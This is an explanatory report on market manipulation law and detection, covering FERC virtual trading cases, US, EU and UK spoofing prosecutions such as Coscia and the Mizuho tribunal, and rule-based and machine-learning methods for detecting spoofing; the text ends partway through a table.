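| From A to B and from B to A at the same time | Any gain on one trade was a loss on the other | $455,730 |
| Between SOUTHIMP and SOUTHEXP | The two locations had the same price | $106,401 |
| Between NCMPAIMP and NCMPAEXP | The prices differed only slightly | $716,227 |

The trades in the last row made $100,642 from price differences but cost about $532,060 to place, so without the rebate they would have lost over $430,000. The round trips in the first row come very close to being strictly dominated by not trading. Without the rebate, they would have cost money and earned nothing however prices moved, unless only one of the paired trades went through. FERC alleged that both went through 99 percent of the time.

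The trades were profitable with the rebate. They were dominated only under the narrower goal of profiting from changes in price differences, so FERC's case depended on showing that traders were supposed to have that goal. The court found this plausible. Regulators allow virtual trading mainly because traders who predict prices well bring the day-ahead and real-time markets closer together, which round trips can't do. In orders from 2008, FERC had also objected to the idea of people trading just to collect the rebate. The court called City Power's trades "sham transactions" because they looked like bets on prices but were designed not to be.

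City Power argued that it had deceived nobody, because it had given PJM the location, price and size of every trade. The court answered that PJM's computers received about 600 such bids a day and accepted any in the right form. The court compared the trades to a counterfeit bill with "NOT REAL!" written in tiny letters in the corner. According to FERC, the firm also kept its trades small to avoid attention. In instant messages, one partner called the plan "dirty dirty" and added "but legal I guess".

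This was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the court had to assume that FERC's allegations were true. City Power could still have tried to prove that traders were free to seek the rebate, but it settled instead. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2017), the firm paid a $9 million penalty, and its owner, K. Stephen Tsingas, paid a $1.42 million penalty, returned $1.3 million and accepted a three-year trading ban. Neither admitted wrongdoing. Such settlements are common. By November 2016, according to the law firm Cadwalader, FERC's staff had settled 24 manipulation cases and taken only two to administrative proceedings, with six more in federal court. We therefore learn less about how reliable the inference is from a long list of penalties than we would from the same number of verdicts.

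### Bad bets and private information

Ledgerwood and Carpenter point out that about half of all trades in a fair market lose money, so a loss alone proves little. An investigator has to compare the trade with the alternatives the trader had at the time. This is easy in the invented gas example, where the trader sold at $2.80 while buyers were offering $3.00. It was harder at Velva, where the traders could not know the real-time price when they placed their trades.

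Investigators therefore look for repeated losses. If each trade independently has an even chance of losing, the chance of 20 losses in a row is less than one in a million. But as with canceled orders, 20 trades based on the same mistaken theory provide little more evidence than one. Continuing to trade after the theory has visibly failed does count against the trader, though stubbornness could also explain it.

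The accused may also claim to have known something that others didn't. Ledgerwood and Carpenter imagine someone who sells a $500,000 condominium for $100,000, which lowers an index of 20 recent sales to $480,000. The seller then buys 50 similar condominiums at the index price, losing $400,000 on the first deal but saving $1 million on the rest. The seller could say that the first condominium had hidden defects, that nobody could have predicted the effect on the index, and that buying 50 more was a sensible response to falling prices. Because the index did fall, the seller would also look like a good judge of the market.

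Ledgerwood and Carpenter reply that a regulator should presume every trade to be legitimate until the regulator shows that it stands out from normal market activity. The regulator should then rule out the plausible innocent explanations, but not every conceivable one. This standard is much easier to meet than true dominance, which requires that no possible course of beliefs and news could justify the trades. They think the burden of proof should at some point shift to the trader, since an unusually large loss or a long run of losses makes private information less likely. But they concede that intent is hard to prove from trading data without messages, recordings or a witness. In *CFTC v. Wilson*, for example, the judge accepted that a firm whose bids looked too high had believed the contract was worth more.

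FERC's settlement with Louis Dreyfus addressed the problem of traders thinking up explanations after they trade. For each virtual trade, the company had to log the congestion it hoped to profit from, or any other reason for the trade, and keep the log for at least three years. An investigator can then check the logged reasons against later trades.

### Hedges

Many honest companies hold positions that gain when their own sales go badly. A company with 20,000 units of gas in storage may buy contracts that pay out if the price falls, to offset some of its loss on the gas. An investigator who looked only for a loss and a matching gain would flag this hedge.

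Position sizes help tell the two apart. In the gas example, a company with contracts on 20,000 units gains $1,000 from its cheap sale and loses $4,000. Ledgerwood and Carpenter show that a manipulator who lowers a price by selling needs a target larger than the trigger, so they would treat any smaller position as a hedge. A firm rule like this would help traders. In *A Comparison of Anti-Manipulation Rules*, Ledgerwood and Harris (2012) complain that neither American nor European law provided safe harbors, meaning conduct that traders could be sure was legal. But the rule works only if the regulator can see all of a trader's positions. Some contracts never pass through an exchange, and some benefits, such as a better reputation, don't appear in any account.

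The order of events is less helpful for telling hedgers from manipulators, because both usually take their positions before the price moves. A target can even come about by luck. In a case study presented by FERC (2021), a company already held a position that gained from lower gas prices in Houston when Hurricane Ike reduced demand there in 2008. FERC's staff say the company then devised a scheme to keep prices down.

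*FERC Approves $927,990 Civil Penalty Against Green Plains Inc* (Perrow and Farber, 2025) describes a settlement with an ethanol producer that sold gas at a Michigan hub in early 2023, at a loss or for almost no profit, while holding contracts that gained if the hub's index fell. Its sales made up 25 to 36 percent of the volume in the index. By the formula above, if other sellers didn't react, such a company would need contracts on roughly three to four times as much gas as it sold to profit from selling cheaply. Green Plains held contracts on many times its physical gas, and FERC rejected the idea that its sales were part of a legitimate hedge. The company had gained only $19,069, but FERC's staff had raised concerns about similar trading in 2021. Green Plains neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. For two years, it may not make sales at the hub that could affect the index while it holds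 contracts tied to that index.

### Antitrust's no-economic-sense test

Courts face a similar problem when a powerful company does something that hurts its rivals, since ordinary competition hurts rivals too. One proposed solution is the no-economic-sense test, best known from a brief that the US government filed with the Supreme Court in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2003. According to the brief, conduct is exclusionary only if it would make no economic sense for the company if it did not tend to eliminate or lessen competition. The Court ruled for Verizon without adopting the test.

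Suppose a company sells printers for $80 that cost $100 to make. If each buyer also buys ink that earns the company $50, the low price makes sense whether or not any rival goes out of business. If there is no ink, and the company can recover its losses only by driving out rivals and then raising prices, the low price fails the test. In both antitrust and manipulation cases, the investigator excludes the suspected benefit and checks whether the conduct would still have been profitable. Ledgerwood and Carpenter quote a securities case, *SEC v. Masri*, in which the court reasoned similarly: "but for the manipulative intent, the defendant would not have conducted the transaction."

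Market manipulation law and antitrust law still address different harms. Ledgerwood, Keyte and colleagues (2019), in *The Intersection of Market Manipulation Law and Monopolization Under the Sherman Act*, point out that a manipulation typically distorts a market only while it lasts, whereas antitrust law deals with more durable harm to competition. They doubt that courts should infer monopoly power from a brief price distortion.

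A main criticism of the no-economic-sense test, made by the economist Steven Salop in 2006, is that it measures what the company gave up instead of what consumers lost. Suppose the printer company signs exclusive deals with shops that save it $1 per printer in delivery costs, but also shut out its only rival and let it charge $40 more. The deals would be profitable even if they didn't harm the rival, so they pass the test despite the much larger harm to consumers.

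### Manipulation without a loss

A search for uneconomic trading has the same blind spot. Counting forgone profit as a loss partly fixes this. If the gas trader had originally paid $2.50 per unit, selling at $2.80 would have shown a $6,000 profit on the books while still giving up $4,000. But the regulator then has to prove that the trader knew about the better price.

Manipulation doesn't always involve forgone profit, because a company with enough market power can profit directly from moving a price. KeySpan, an electricity producer in New York, had a financial contract that gained if the price of generating capacity rose, and it bid high in the capacity auction. FERC's staff concluded in 2008 that this was not manipulation, since the bids were neither fraudulent nor uneconomic and the market's rules allowed them. The Justice Department then pursued KeySpan under antitrust law, and the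 company agreed to pay $12 million. Screening for market power means checking for prices above cost, so a regulator who checked only for uneconomic sales below cost would have missed KeySpan.

Ledgerwood and Carpenter argue that FERC's staff reasoned badly, because even a profitable trade can trigger a manipulation if the trader makes it to benefit a target. Their definition may be right, but it makes detection harder. KeySpan's bids made sense without the contract, so nothing about them suggested that it existed.

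False information is another trigger that can cost the manipulator nothing. A spoofer's false orders are an example, so an investigator needs evidence other than losses to prove that the spoofer never meant to trade.

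## Spoofing and the proof of intent in court

Placing an order and canceling it are both legal in the United States, so only the trader's intention when placing the order can make it a spoof. Prosecutors don't have to show that the price moved, but they must prove what the trader was thinking, often for a fraction of a second several years before the trial. Order records are central to these cases, and in the main American ones prosecutors also had testimony from people who had written the trader's software or sat at the next desk.

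### What the US ban requires

In 2010, Congress passed three rules on disruptive trading together, which the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* quotes. One forbids traders to violate bids or offers, which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. This is close to a ban on dominated actions, and its wording doesn't mention the trader's state of mind. Another forbids "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period. The third bans spoofing and requires "the intent to cancel".

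Suppose three traders each offer to sell 200 contracts. Ann wants to frighten buyers and will cancel the offer once she has. Ben would be glad to sell, but he knows he will probably cancel, because he cancels 98 percent of his orders. Carla has switched on new software without checking whether it cancels orders at random. Only Ann is spoofing, because only she has specific intent, meaning that canceling is part of her purpose. Ben merely knows what is likely to happen, and Carla is reckless, because she takes an obvious risk without caring about the result.

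Criminal cases require stronger proof than civil ones. In a criminal trial, the jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the regulator has to show only that its account is more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities" in Britain, the "preponderance of the evidence" in the US). If jurors think there is a 70 percent chance that a trader meant to cancel, they should acquit, but a civil court that thinks the same should rule against the trader. The CFTC still has to prove "some degree of intent, or scienter, beyond recklessness" in its civil spoofing cases, according to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*.

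| Type of case | State of mind required | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| US prosecution for spoofing | Intent to cancel when placing the order | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| US prosecution for fraud | Intent to defraud | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| CFTC civil case for spoofing | Intent to cancel | Balance of probabilities |
| CFTC civil case for disorderly trading at the close | Intent or recklessness | Balance of probabilities |
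| UK regulator's case over false orders | No real wish to trade, but no need for intent to manipulate | Balance of probabilities |

Planning to cancel an order under certain conditions is not enough to make it spoofing. A wheat farmer who will withdraw an offer if the harvest forecast worsens still hopes to sell if it doesn't. Judge Ripple made the same point about fill-or-kill orders, which the exchange cancels unless they trade immediately and in full. Traders who place these orders know that many will be cancelled, but they want the orders to trade.

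### The Coscia trial

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs from a designer named Jeremiah Park and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round of copper trading, his software offered to sell five contracts at 32755, a little above the market price, and then posted large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The apparent demand raised the price, and the five contracts sold. The software then bid for five contracts at 32750 and posted offers to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices. The price fell, the bid filled, and the software canceled those offers. The round took about two thirds of a second and earned Coscia a profit of the smallest possible price step on each of five contracts. He repeated this tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million.

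Prosecutors charged him only for his trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, but the jury also heard a good deal about the Intercontinental Exchange, where he had used the same programs.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of 24,814 | About 52% of his 6,782 small orders |
| Share that filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
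| Share open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

The average order Coscia showed to the market was about sixteen times as large as his average filled order, an order-to-fill ratio of about 1,600 percent. Other traders' ratios ranged from 91 to 264 percent. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only trader his team had looked at in that period who used two sizes with a completely different cancellation rate for each.

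Park explained the figures in his testimony, saying that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and be used to "pump" the market. The software canceled the large orders when a set time had passed (usually milliseconds), when a large order began to fill, or when the small order had filled completely. Each trigger sounds like a condition the wheat farmer might set, but together they left almost no circumstances in which a large order could trade in full, unless somebody took it faster than the software could react. Ripple concluded that Coscia had intended all along to cancel every time, not only under certain circumstances.

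Coscia said he had noticed from years of watching the screen that people traded more when one side of the market was larger than the other, and he had wanted a program that made lopsided markets. This comes close to admitting the scheme, because on his account the large orders were a way to get other people to trade. At trial he added that the small orders had no such triggers because they carried less risk, which he had thought was common sense. His lawyers argued that the large orders were real because anyone could trade against them and thousands of trades had resulted.

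The jury convicted Coscia on all counts, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, he argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders and that nothing tangible in the law separated his intentions from theirs. The court replied that his conduct was so clearly illegal that he couldn't complain about how the law might treat others. It added that prosecutors could charge only people they believed a jury would find had intended to cancel. This answers the objection that the law was too vague, but it doesn't explain how to identify such people from their order records.

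### What the statistics would have proved without the program

Coscia's overall cancellation rate would have proved nothing. About 12 percent of his orders on the Intercontinental Exchange traded, counting large and small orders together, so he canceled about 88 percent, which is less than the rate he called normal.

The gap between his large and small orders is much better evidence. He placed both in the same markets during the same weeks, so slow software or a general habit of changing his mind can't explain why the small ones were about a hundred times as likely to trade. But the gap doesn't show when he decided to cancel. A nervous trader might place large orders in good faith and withdraw them at the first sign of trouble because a large loss would hurt more, and few of his large orders would fill either.

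To rule out the nervous trader, an investigator could look at what happened just before each cancellation. A trader who is afraid of a loss should react mostly to news and price changes. If the trader instead cancelled the large orders whenever the small order on the other side filled, over thousands of trades, fear would be a poor explanation. The exchange's records show when orders were filled and cancelled, so an investigator could probably have inferred the third trigger without Park's help.

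Unlike the timing, Park's testimony proved that Coscia had decided to cancel before placing the order, because he had requested the rules in advance. This mattered because the law requires intent at the moment of placement. The words "decoy" and "pump" also showed what the large orders were for, which the timing could not. The appeals court relied on all this evidence together and said that no single piece necessarily established spoofing. It considered only whether a rational jury could have convicted Coscia, so it did not decide whether the statistics alone would have been enough.

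### Traders who placed orders by hand

Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak traded precious metals at JPMorgan and entered their orders manually, so there was no code to examine. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Chicago, describes the evidence against them in *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025), which lawyers usually call *Smith*. The same court decided Coscia's appeal.

Kumar Venkataraman, a finance expert, testified about 100 episodes of trading. Smith filled 0.18 percent of the contracts in his large, suspected spoof orders and 79.11 percent of those in his genuine ones. For Nowak, the figures were 0.22 and 90.11 percent. The court noted that the two men's broader trading showed the same pattern, which matters because percentages from selected episodes can exaggerate one. Venkataraman said that there was no "economically rational" reason for the pattern if they had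 wanted the large orders to trade. His reasoning to the jury was an inference from a dominated action. The defense replied that the trading was just as consistent with innocence.

Three former colleagues who admitted to spoofing also testified. John Edmonds, who sat next to the two men, said they had taught him how to do it. Christian Trunz said he once saw Smith throw his glasses at the screen because a spoof order had filled. If Trunz was right about which order it was, Smith's reaction is better evidence of intent than any cancellation rate, because a trader who wanted the trade would have been pleased. However, all three witnesses were cooperating with the authorities, so they had a reason to give testimony that helped the prosecution.

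After a week of deliberation the jurors said that they were deadlocked. Two days later they convicted both men on every charge except conspiracy.

On appeal, Smith and Nowak argued that they had at most a conditional intent to cancel the large orders if the small ones filled. The law firm Thompson Coburn had argued years earlier, in *Was that trader really spoofing*, that the statute covers only an unqualified intention to cancel. The trial judge had told the jury to look for an unconditional purpose, but the Seventh Circuit thought the word "unconditional" added nothing. It reasoned that someone willing to trade under some conditions doesn't intend to cancel, while a spoofer waits for the real order to fill because that is "the whole point of spoofing".

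A dealer who was genuinely willing either to buy 10 contracts or to sell 200, and who withdrew one order when the other filled, would leave much the same records as Smith, so the two would be hard to tell apart from the records alone. The difference is whether the dealer would have accepted the sale of 200. That sale almost never happened in Smith's case, but his colleagues testified that he was angry when it did.

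### Spoofing as fraud

James Vorley and Cedric Chanu traded precious metals at Deutsche Bank. Prosecutors indicted them in July 2018 for trading between 2009 and 2011, and in November 2019 widened the period to 2008 through 2013. They charged the two men with wire fraud because the ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011 and gives prosecutors five years to bring a charge, while they have ten years for wire fraud that affects a bank. Wire fraud requires a scheme to defraud, an intent to defraud, electronic communications across state lines, and a falsehood that could influence the victim's decision.

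The traders answered that they had never said anything false, because an order consists of a price and a quantity, and theirs were open to anyone who wanted to trade. In the Northern District of Illinois' *United States of America v. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu*, the trial judge held that wire fraud doesn't require an express false statement. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. James Vorley* (2022) agreed. The appeals court said that a trader who places an order signals an intent to buy or sell, though without promising never to cancel it. Sending that signal while secretly intending the opposite is, the court said, a half-truth, or implied misrepresentation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *Vorley v. United States*.

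Vorley and Chanu's use of iceberg orders, which show the market only a fraction of their size, is evidence of their purpose. Close to 90 percent of the quantity in their iceberg orders filled, compared with only about 0.2 percent in their fully visible ones. Traders use icebergs because a large visible offer tends to push the price down before they have finished selling. Vorley and Chanu hid the size of the orders they wanted to fill and displayed the others in full. Displaying a large order isn't strictly dominated, because on many exchanges the hidden part of an iceberg loses its place in the queue. But it is odd to risk moving the price against yourself by displaying an order, then withdraw it before its place in the queue can be of any use.

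In the *Smith* appeal, the defense also argued that the people who traded with a spoofer got exactly the contracts they agreed to, at the agreed price, so the lie concerned market conditions and not the bargain itself. Some appeals courts had accepted such reasoning in other kinds of fraud case. The Supreme Court rejected it in 2025 in *Kousisis v. United States*, about a contractor who won painting work in Philadelphia by pretending to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Court held that it is fraud to use an important lie to get someone to enter a contract and hand over money, whether or not the victim ends up poorer. The Seventh Circuit applied this ruling to spoofing and said that the defendants would have lost even without it.

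At the same time, the court decided the appeal of a third JPMorgan trader, Christopher Jordan, who admitted that he had spoofed. He had told an FBI agent that he did it "to mislead the market" but "did not think what he was doing was wrong". His lawyers asked the trial judge to tell the jury that a person who acts in good faith has no intent to defraud. The judge refused, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the refusal because prosecutors already have to prove an intent to defraud, which rules out good faith. The court had reasoned the same way in the Vorley and Chanu case. The law firm Quinn Emanuel complains in *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* that this reasoning makes the refusal of such an instruction effectively unreviewable.

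The ruling on Jordan required that he knew he was trying to mislead others with orders he meant to cancel, but not that he knew this was illegal or wrong. Prosecutors used a sworn statement from 2010, in which Jordan denied ever placing an order he didn't intend to execute, as evidence of his state of mind. Presumably they reasoned that people seldom lie about conduct they think is innocent.

### US enforcement in 2026

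In the United States, the CFTC brought 13 new enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 58 the year before, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). David Miller, its enforcement director, announced in 2026 that the "era of regulation by enforcement is over", and the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) took this to mean that the agency would stop using enforcement cases to set policy. Spoofing still fell within one of Miller's five priorities. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Issues New Policy on Criminal Enforcement for Regulatory Violations* reports that the agency also promised to list the criminal offenses in its field and the state of mind each requires.

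*Data Reveals Pivot In Feds' Financial Fraud Priorities* (Hinton and Huffman, 2026) describes how the Justice Department moved its market-integrity prosecutions to a new National Fraud Enforcement Division, then returned them to the Criminal Division's Fraud Section in May 2026. The Fraud Section has since continued to prosecute an investment fund founder named Wang for spoofing. Wang accepted a permanent injunction in a parallel civil case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The moves between divisions affect which cases the government brings and who brings them, but they don't change what the government has to prove.

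### Misleading signals in EU and UK law

European law starts from the effect of an order. Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, placing an order is manipulation if the order gives, or is likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. Traders have a defense if they can establish that they acted for legitimate reasons and in line with an accepted market practice. A supplementary regulation names spoofing as an example of manipulation. The Market Abuse Regulation applied in Britain from July 2016, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

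Intent can still matter under these rules, although a literal reading might seem to make it irrelevant. The Upper Tribunal explains why in *Lopez Gonzalez, Sheth and Urra v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), using an example from a 2020 judgment about trading in Burford Capital shares. Two people each offer shares at £10 and then withdraw the offer. One wants to sell at that price but finds no buyer, while the other never wants to sell and hopes to push the price down. Both send the market the same signal, but only the second person's signal is false. What an order signals is therefore an objective question, but whether the signal is false can depend on what the trader wanted.

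A UK regulator still has an easier task than an American prosecutor. It doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to manipulate the market or realized the signal was misleading, and it needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. But the judge in the Burford case was skeptical of statistics alone. He rejected an expert's opinion that repeatedly placing and canceling orders within a very short time is strong evidence of manipulation, because someone honestly trying to sell a large holding at a good price may do the same.

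The 2025 case concerned three traders of Italian government bond futures at Mizuho International in London. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, accused them of spoofing on 233 occasions in June and July 2016. The FCA calculated that 1.5 percent of their large orders were partly or fully filled, compared with 72.28 percent for other traders. It had no message or recording of them discussing a scheme, and the hearing took place more than eight years after the trades.

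The traders said they had wanted the large orders to trade. Diego Urra, who ran the desk, and Poojan Sheth, its junior member, said that the orders were a way to discover information. If a client had secretly split a large deal among several banks, another dealer might be in a hurry to hedge and would take a large order even at a poor price. Jorge Lopez said that he was hedging in advance against requests he expected from clients. The tribunal compared these explanations with the records in some detail:

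- Many of Urra's large orders lasted only a few seconds, too short a time to test his theory. He placed some late in the day, when he could hardly expect another dealer to pay extra to hedge.
- Sheth tried to buy 500 contracts and then to sell 500 within a single episode, and kept no notes of anything he had learned.
- Lopez and Urra, who said they were following different strategies, once canceled large orders 0.135 seconds apart.

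Lopez's cancellations came close to revealing a trigger like Coscia's. In ten episodes the FCA chose for closer examination, his large orders stayed open for 3 to 16 seconds, but in eight of them he canceled less than three seconds after the small order on the other side filled. The small order's fill predicted when he would cancel much better than the age of the large order did.

The tribunal found that all three had committed market abuse and acted dishonestly. It upheld their bans from the industry and set fines of £223,400 for Urra, £100,000 for Lopez and £57,600 for Sheth. Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case* advises firms to record the purpose and results of unusual strategies at the time, because the tribunal counted the lack of such records against the traders.

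The tribunal also listed facts that didn't fit the FCA's case. Fourteen of Sheth's large orders had no small order on the opposite side that could have benefited. In his typical episode, spoofing would have saved only about €175, and some of Lopez's small orders were for five contracts or even one. The traders had given two different explanations, though conspirators might have been expected to agree on one. The tribunal decided that the other evidence heavily outweighed these difficulties, but a jury that had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt might have found them more troubling.

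The FCA chose its 233 episodes partly because a large order overlapped with a small one on the other side, so finding that overlap in every episode is not evidence of anything. Lopez's full record is more informative. He placed 88 large orders in the two months, and all but five overlapped with a small order. To judge how suspicious that is, we would also need to know how often he had a small order open when he was not placing a large one.

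## How spoofing is detected in order data

The fill rates that prosecutors showed the Coscia jury came from a trader whom investigators already suspected. A surveillance team must first find suspects among millions of orders placed and canceled for ordinary reasons. Most detection methods search for the visible pattern of a spoof, a large order that is canceled soon after a small order on the other side fills. A newer approach estimates how far an order could have moved the price and whether that would have been worth the risk to a spoofer.

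### Threshold rules

A threshold rule flags an order that meets a few numerical conditions. Common ones concern how large the order was compared with the rest of the book, how far it was from the best price, how quickly the trader canceled it, and whether the same trader had an order filled on the opposite side. Tuccella, Nadler and Şerban (2021), in *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model*, applied a rule of this kind to cryptocurrency exchanges. It flags a canceled order if all of the following hold:

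- V > θ₁ × V₂₅
- δ < θ₂
- Δσ > θ₃

V is the size of the canceled order, and V₂₅ is the total volume at the 25 best prices on its side of the book. δ is the order's distance from the best price, and Δσ is the change in price volatility, which a successful spoof should increase. Someone has to choose the cutoffs θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. In the invented spoof at the start of this report, the whole sell side came to 500 contracts. If θ₁ were 0.2, each false order for 200 contracts would meet the size condition, but a genuine order for 50 would not.

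On March 9, 2020, this rule flagged four orders in a row to buy about 1,500 units of the cryptocurrency ether on the Kraken exchange. It missed other suspicious orders just before and after them, and Tuccella and colleagues had to mark the start and end of the episode by hand. The public data feed also doesn't reveal who placed an order, so the rule can't check whether the same person gained on the other side of the market.

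Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, could check this, because a Canadian regulator gave them records with a code number for each trader. They count an order to buy as a likely spoof if it passes six filters:

- The trader eventually cancels it.
- Its price is higher than the best bid at the time.
- The same trader placed an order to sell at most one second earlier.
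- It is larger than that sell order.
- The trader cancels it within one second after the sell order fills or is itself withdrawn.
- The trader buys nothing during the second in which they place it.

In 127 Canadian stocks between May 2010 and July 2011, an average of 128 orders per stock per day passed these filters. The sell order on the other side filled in only 5 of the 128 cases. Either spoofing rarely works, or many of the 128 orders weren't spoofing. Some could have come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day and earn the spread. Their software often withdraws orders on both sides at once when the price changes. The last filter should exclude many of these orders, but Brogaard and colleagues concede that they can't determine what a trader intended.

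Brogaard and colleagues have some evidence that the filters catch real spoofing. Nearly half of the stocks also traded in the United States, so American law protected them even when the trading took place in Canada. After the US Senate passed the 2010 bill that contained the spoofing ban, successful spoofs in these stocks fell by 1.26 standard deviations compared with stocks listed only in Canada. They also fell by 0.19 standard deviations in the five days after the SEC announced action in a manipulation case. Honest traders had less reason to react to either event, though a nervous market maker might also have cut back on quick cancellations. The ban covered futures, not shares, so Brogaard and colleagues attribute the first drop to the bill's other antifraud provisions and to traders expecting more scrutiny.

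Published rules differ on where a false order should be. The Canadian filters require it to beat the best price on its side, so they would miss the spoofer in the invented example, who placed the false offers above the ask. *Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013) studied Korean records that identified individual accounts and found investors spoofing with orders that had little chance of trading. Until the end of 2001, the Korean exchange published the total volume on each side of the book, according to *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020). An order far from the market therefore made the volume on its side look larger at almost no risk. The exchange stopped publishing the totals in 2002 to discourage spoofing, so a distance cutoff that suited the Korean market in 2001 could have been wrong a year later.

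Time limits have the same problem. A one-second limit is long enough to catch spoofing by software, but it could miss a trader like Jorge Lopez of Mizuho, who often took up to three seconds to cancel his spoof orders after his small order filled.

### Learned classifiers

A learned classifier is a program whose conditions for detecting manipulation come from examples. Researchers label many stretches of order data "manipulated" or "normal", and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

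Tuccella and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. They used data from several cryptocurrency exchanges, including Bitfinex and Kraken, between November 2019 and May 2020, and labeled it with the three-part rule above. They wanted to warn small investors in time to react, so they removed the last two seconds of data before each flagged cancellation, which meant the network had to detect a spoof while it was still in progress.

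The network's average accuracy was 75 percent, on a measure that weights manipulated and normal stretches equally. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The network wrongly flagged 35 percent of the normal stretches and missed 16 percent of the manipulated ones. Results varied widely among the four samples. In the worst, the network raised about 1,000 false alarms while finding 13 or 14 of the 15 manipulated stretches. Networks trained on only one sample averaged a lower 68 percent across all four, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to one market or episode.

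Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, used a network that takes successive snapshots of the order book as a single input and uses no later data. Their data covered five stocks from five American exchanges, with up to 30 price levels in each snapshot, and a labeling algorithm marked the suspicious sequences.

| Task | Accuracy | F1 score |
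|---|---|---|
| Tell buy-side spoofing from sell-side spoofing | 91% | 80 |
| Tell buy-side spoofing, sell-side spoofing and neutral cases apart | 86% | 46 |

The headline figure of 91 percent is for cases the algorithm had already marked as spoofing, so the network only had to decide which side the false orders were on. The task in the second row is closer to what a surveillance team needs to do, which is to tell spoofing from ordinary trading. Accuracy stays high on that task, but the F1 score drops sharply. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of spoofs that the detector finds. When one kind of case is much more common than the others, a detector can get most cases right and still be poor at finding the rare ones. Kularatnam and Stathaki call their experiments preliminary and propose the network as a first filter. Experts would label some of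 the sequences it flags, and software would then rank new ones by how closely they resemble the experts' examples.

### The labeling problem

Both networks learned from labels that another program made, which is circular if the network is meant to improve on that program. Suppose a rule flags canceled orders that make up more than 20 percent of the book, and a spoofer uses orders of 15 percent. The rule labels the spoofer's orders "normal", so a network that correctly flags them is counted as wrong and is trained not to flag them. The rule also labels an honest market maker who often cancels orders of 25 percent "manipulated", which trains the network to flag similar traders. If only half of the rule's flags are right, a network that always matches the rule will have a reported accuracy of 100 percent, even though only half of its flags are right.

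A network can still be useful if it gives the rule's answer sooner, as Tuccella and colleagues intended. It can also smooth over random labeling errors, because they have no consistent pattern for it to learn. But a threshold's errors fall on particular kinds of trader, so the network can learn them as easily as any other pattern. Kularatnam and Stathaki tested their network on labels from a slightly different algorithm, which guards against copying one rule's quirks but not against assumptions that both rules share.

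Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, avoided threshold labels by inserting artificial spoofs into real data. The data covered one day of trading in Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares, with no reported manipulation. Each spoof began with a genuine order two or three times the average size. Within a fraction of a second, ten to fifteen false orders followed on the other side, spread over the five best prices. The genuine order then filled, and the false ones were cancelled together 100 to 500 milliseconds later.

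The detector's first part is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which learns to compress the order book into a short list of numbers. A second network combines these with measures such as the cancellation rate, and learns to represent spoofed stretches with numbers that are close to each other and far from those for normal stretches. A simpler program then flags whatever looks unlike normal trading. The best version found 95 percent of the manipulated orders in the test data, and 40 percent of its flags were right. Without the new training method and order-book encoder, the same network found 73 percent, and 24 percent of its flags were right. In the test, 5 percent of all orders were manipulated, which is presumably a much higher share than in most markets.

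Lin and Yang know which orders they inserted, so their labels for those orders are correct. But the inserted spoofs are only as realistic as their assumptions about spoofing. The genuine order always fills on schedule because they programmed it to, and the other traders in the recorded data can't react to the inserted orders. Any real spoofs that went unreported that day also count as normal trading. The test therefore measures how well a detector finds one kind of simulated spoofing. Even within that kind, most of the networks were worse at detecting spoofs spread over five price levels than spoofs at the best price alone.

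Enforcement cases are another possible source of labels. Verhulst and Pennings (2025), in *Spoofing in US futures markets*, sorted 204 American cases by their economic and legal features. Labels from these cases rest on investigations instead of cutoffs, but investigators tend to find the spoofers whom existing methods can detect, and to pursue the flagrant ones. A detector trained only on traders like Coscia might catch his imitators but miss someone who spoofed twice a week. Nobody has a large sample of order data with reliable labels for both the guilty and the innocent, so the accuracy figures of different detectors can't really be compared.

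### Would the order have paid?

One way to detect spoofing without relying on labels is to work out what a spoofer would want to do. Tao and colleagues begin with a trader who wants to buy two shares. One share is on offer at 10, another at 11, another at 12, and so on. The trader can buy now for 10 + 11 = 21, or wait a moment, by which time all prices will have risen or fallen by 1. If p is the probability that they rise, waiting costs an average of 19(1 − p) + 23p = 19 + 4p.

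The trader can also place a false order to sell one share while waiting. This makes the market look weaker and lowers p, but somebody takes the order with probability q. The trader would then have to buy a third share to replace the one sold, for 1 more than they received. The average cost is therefore 19 + 4p + q, with the new, lower p.

| Choice | Chance of a price rise (p) | Chance that the false order fills (q) | Average cost |
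|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | – | – | 21.00 |
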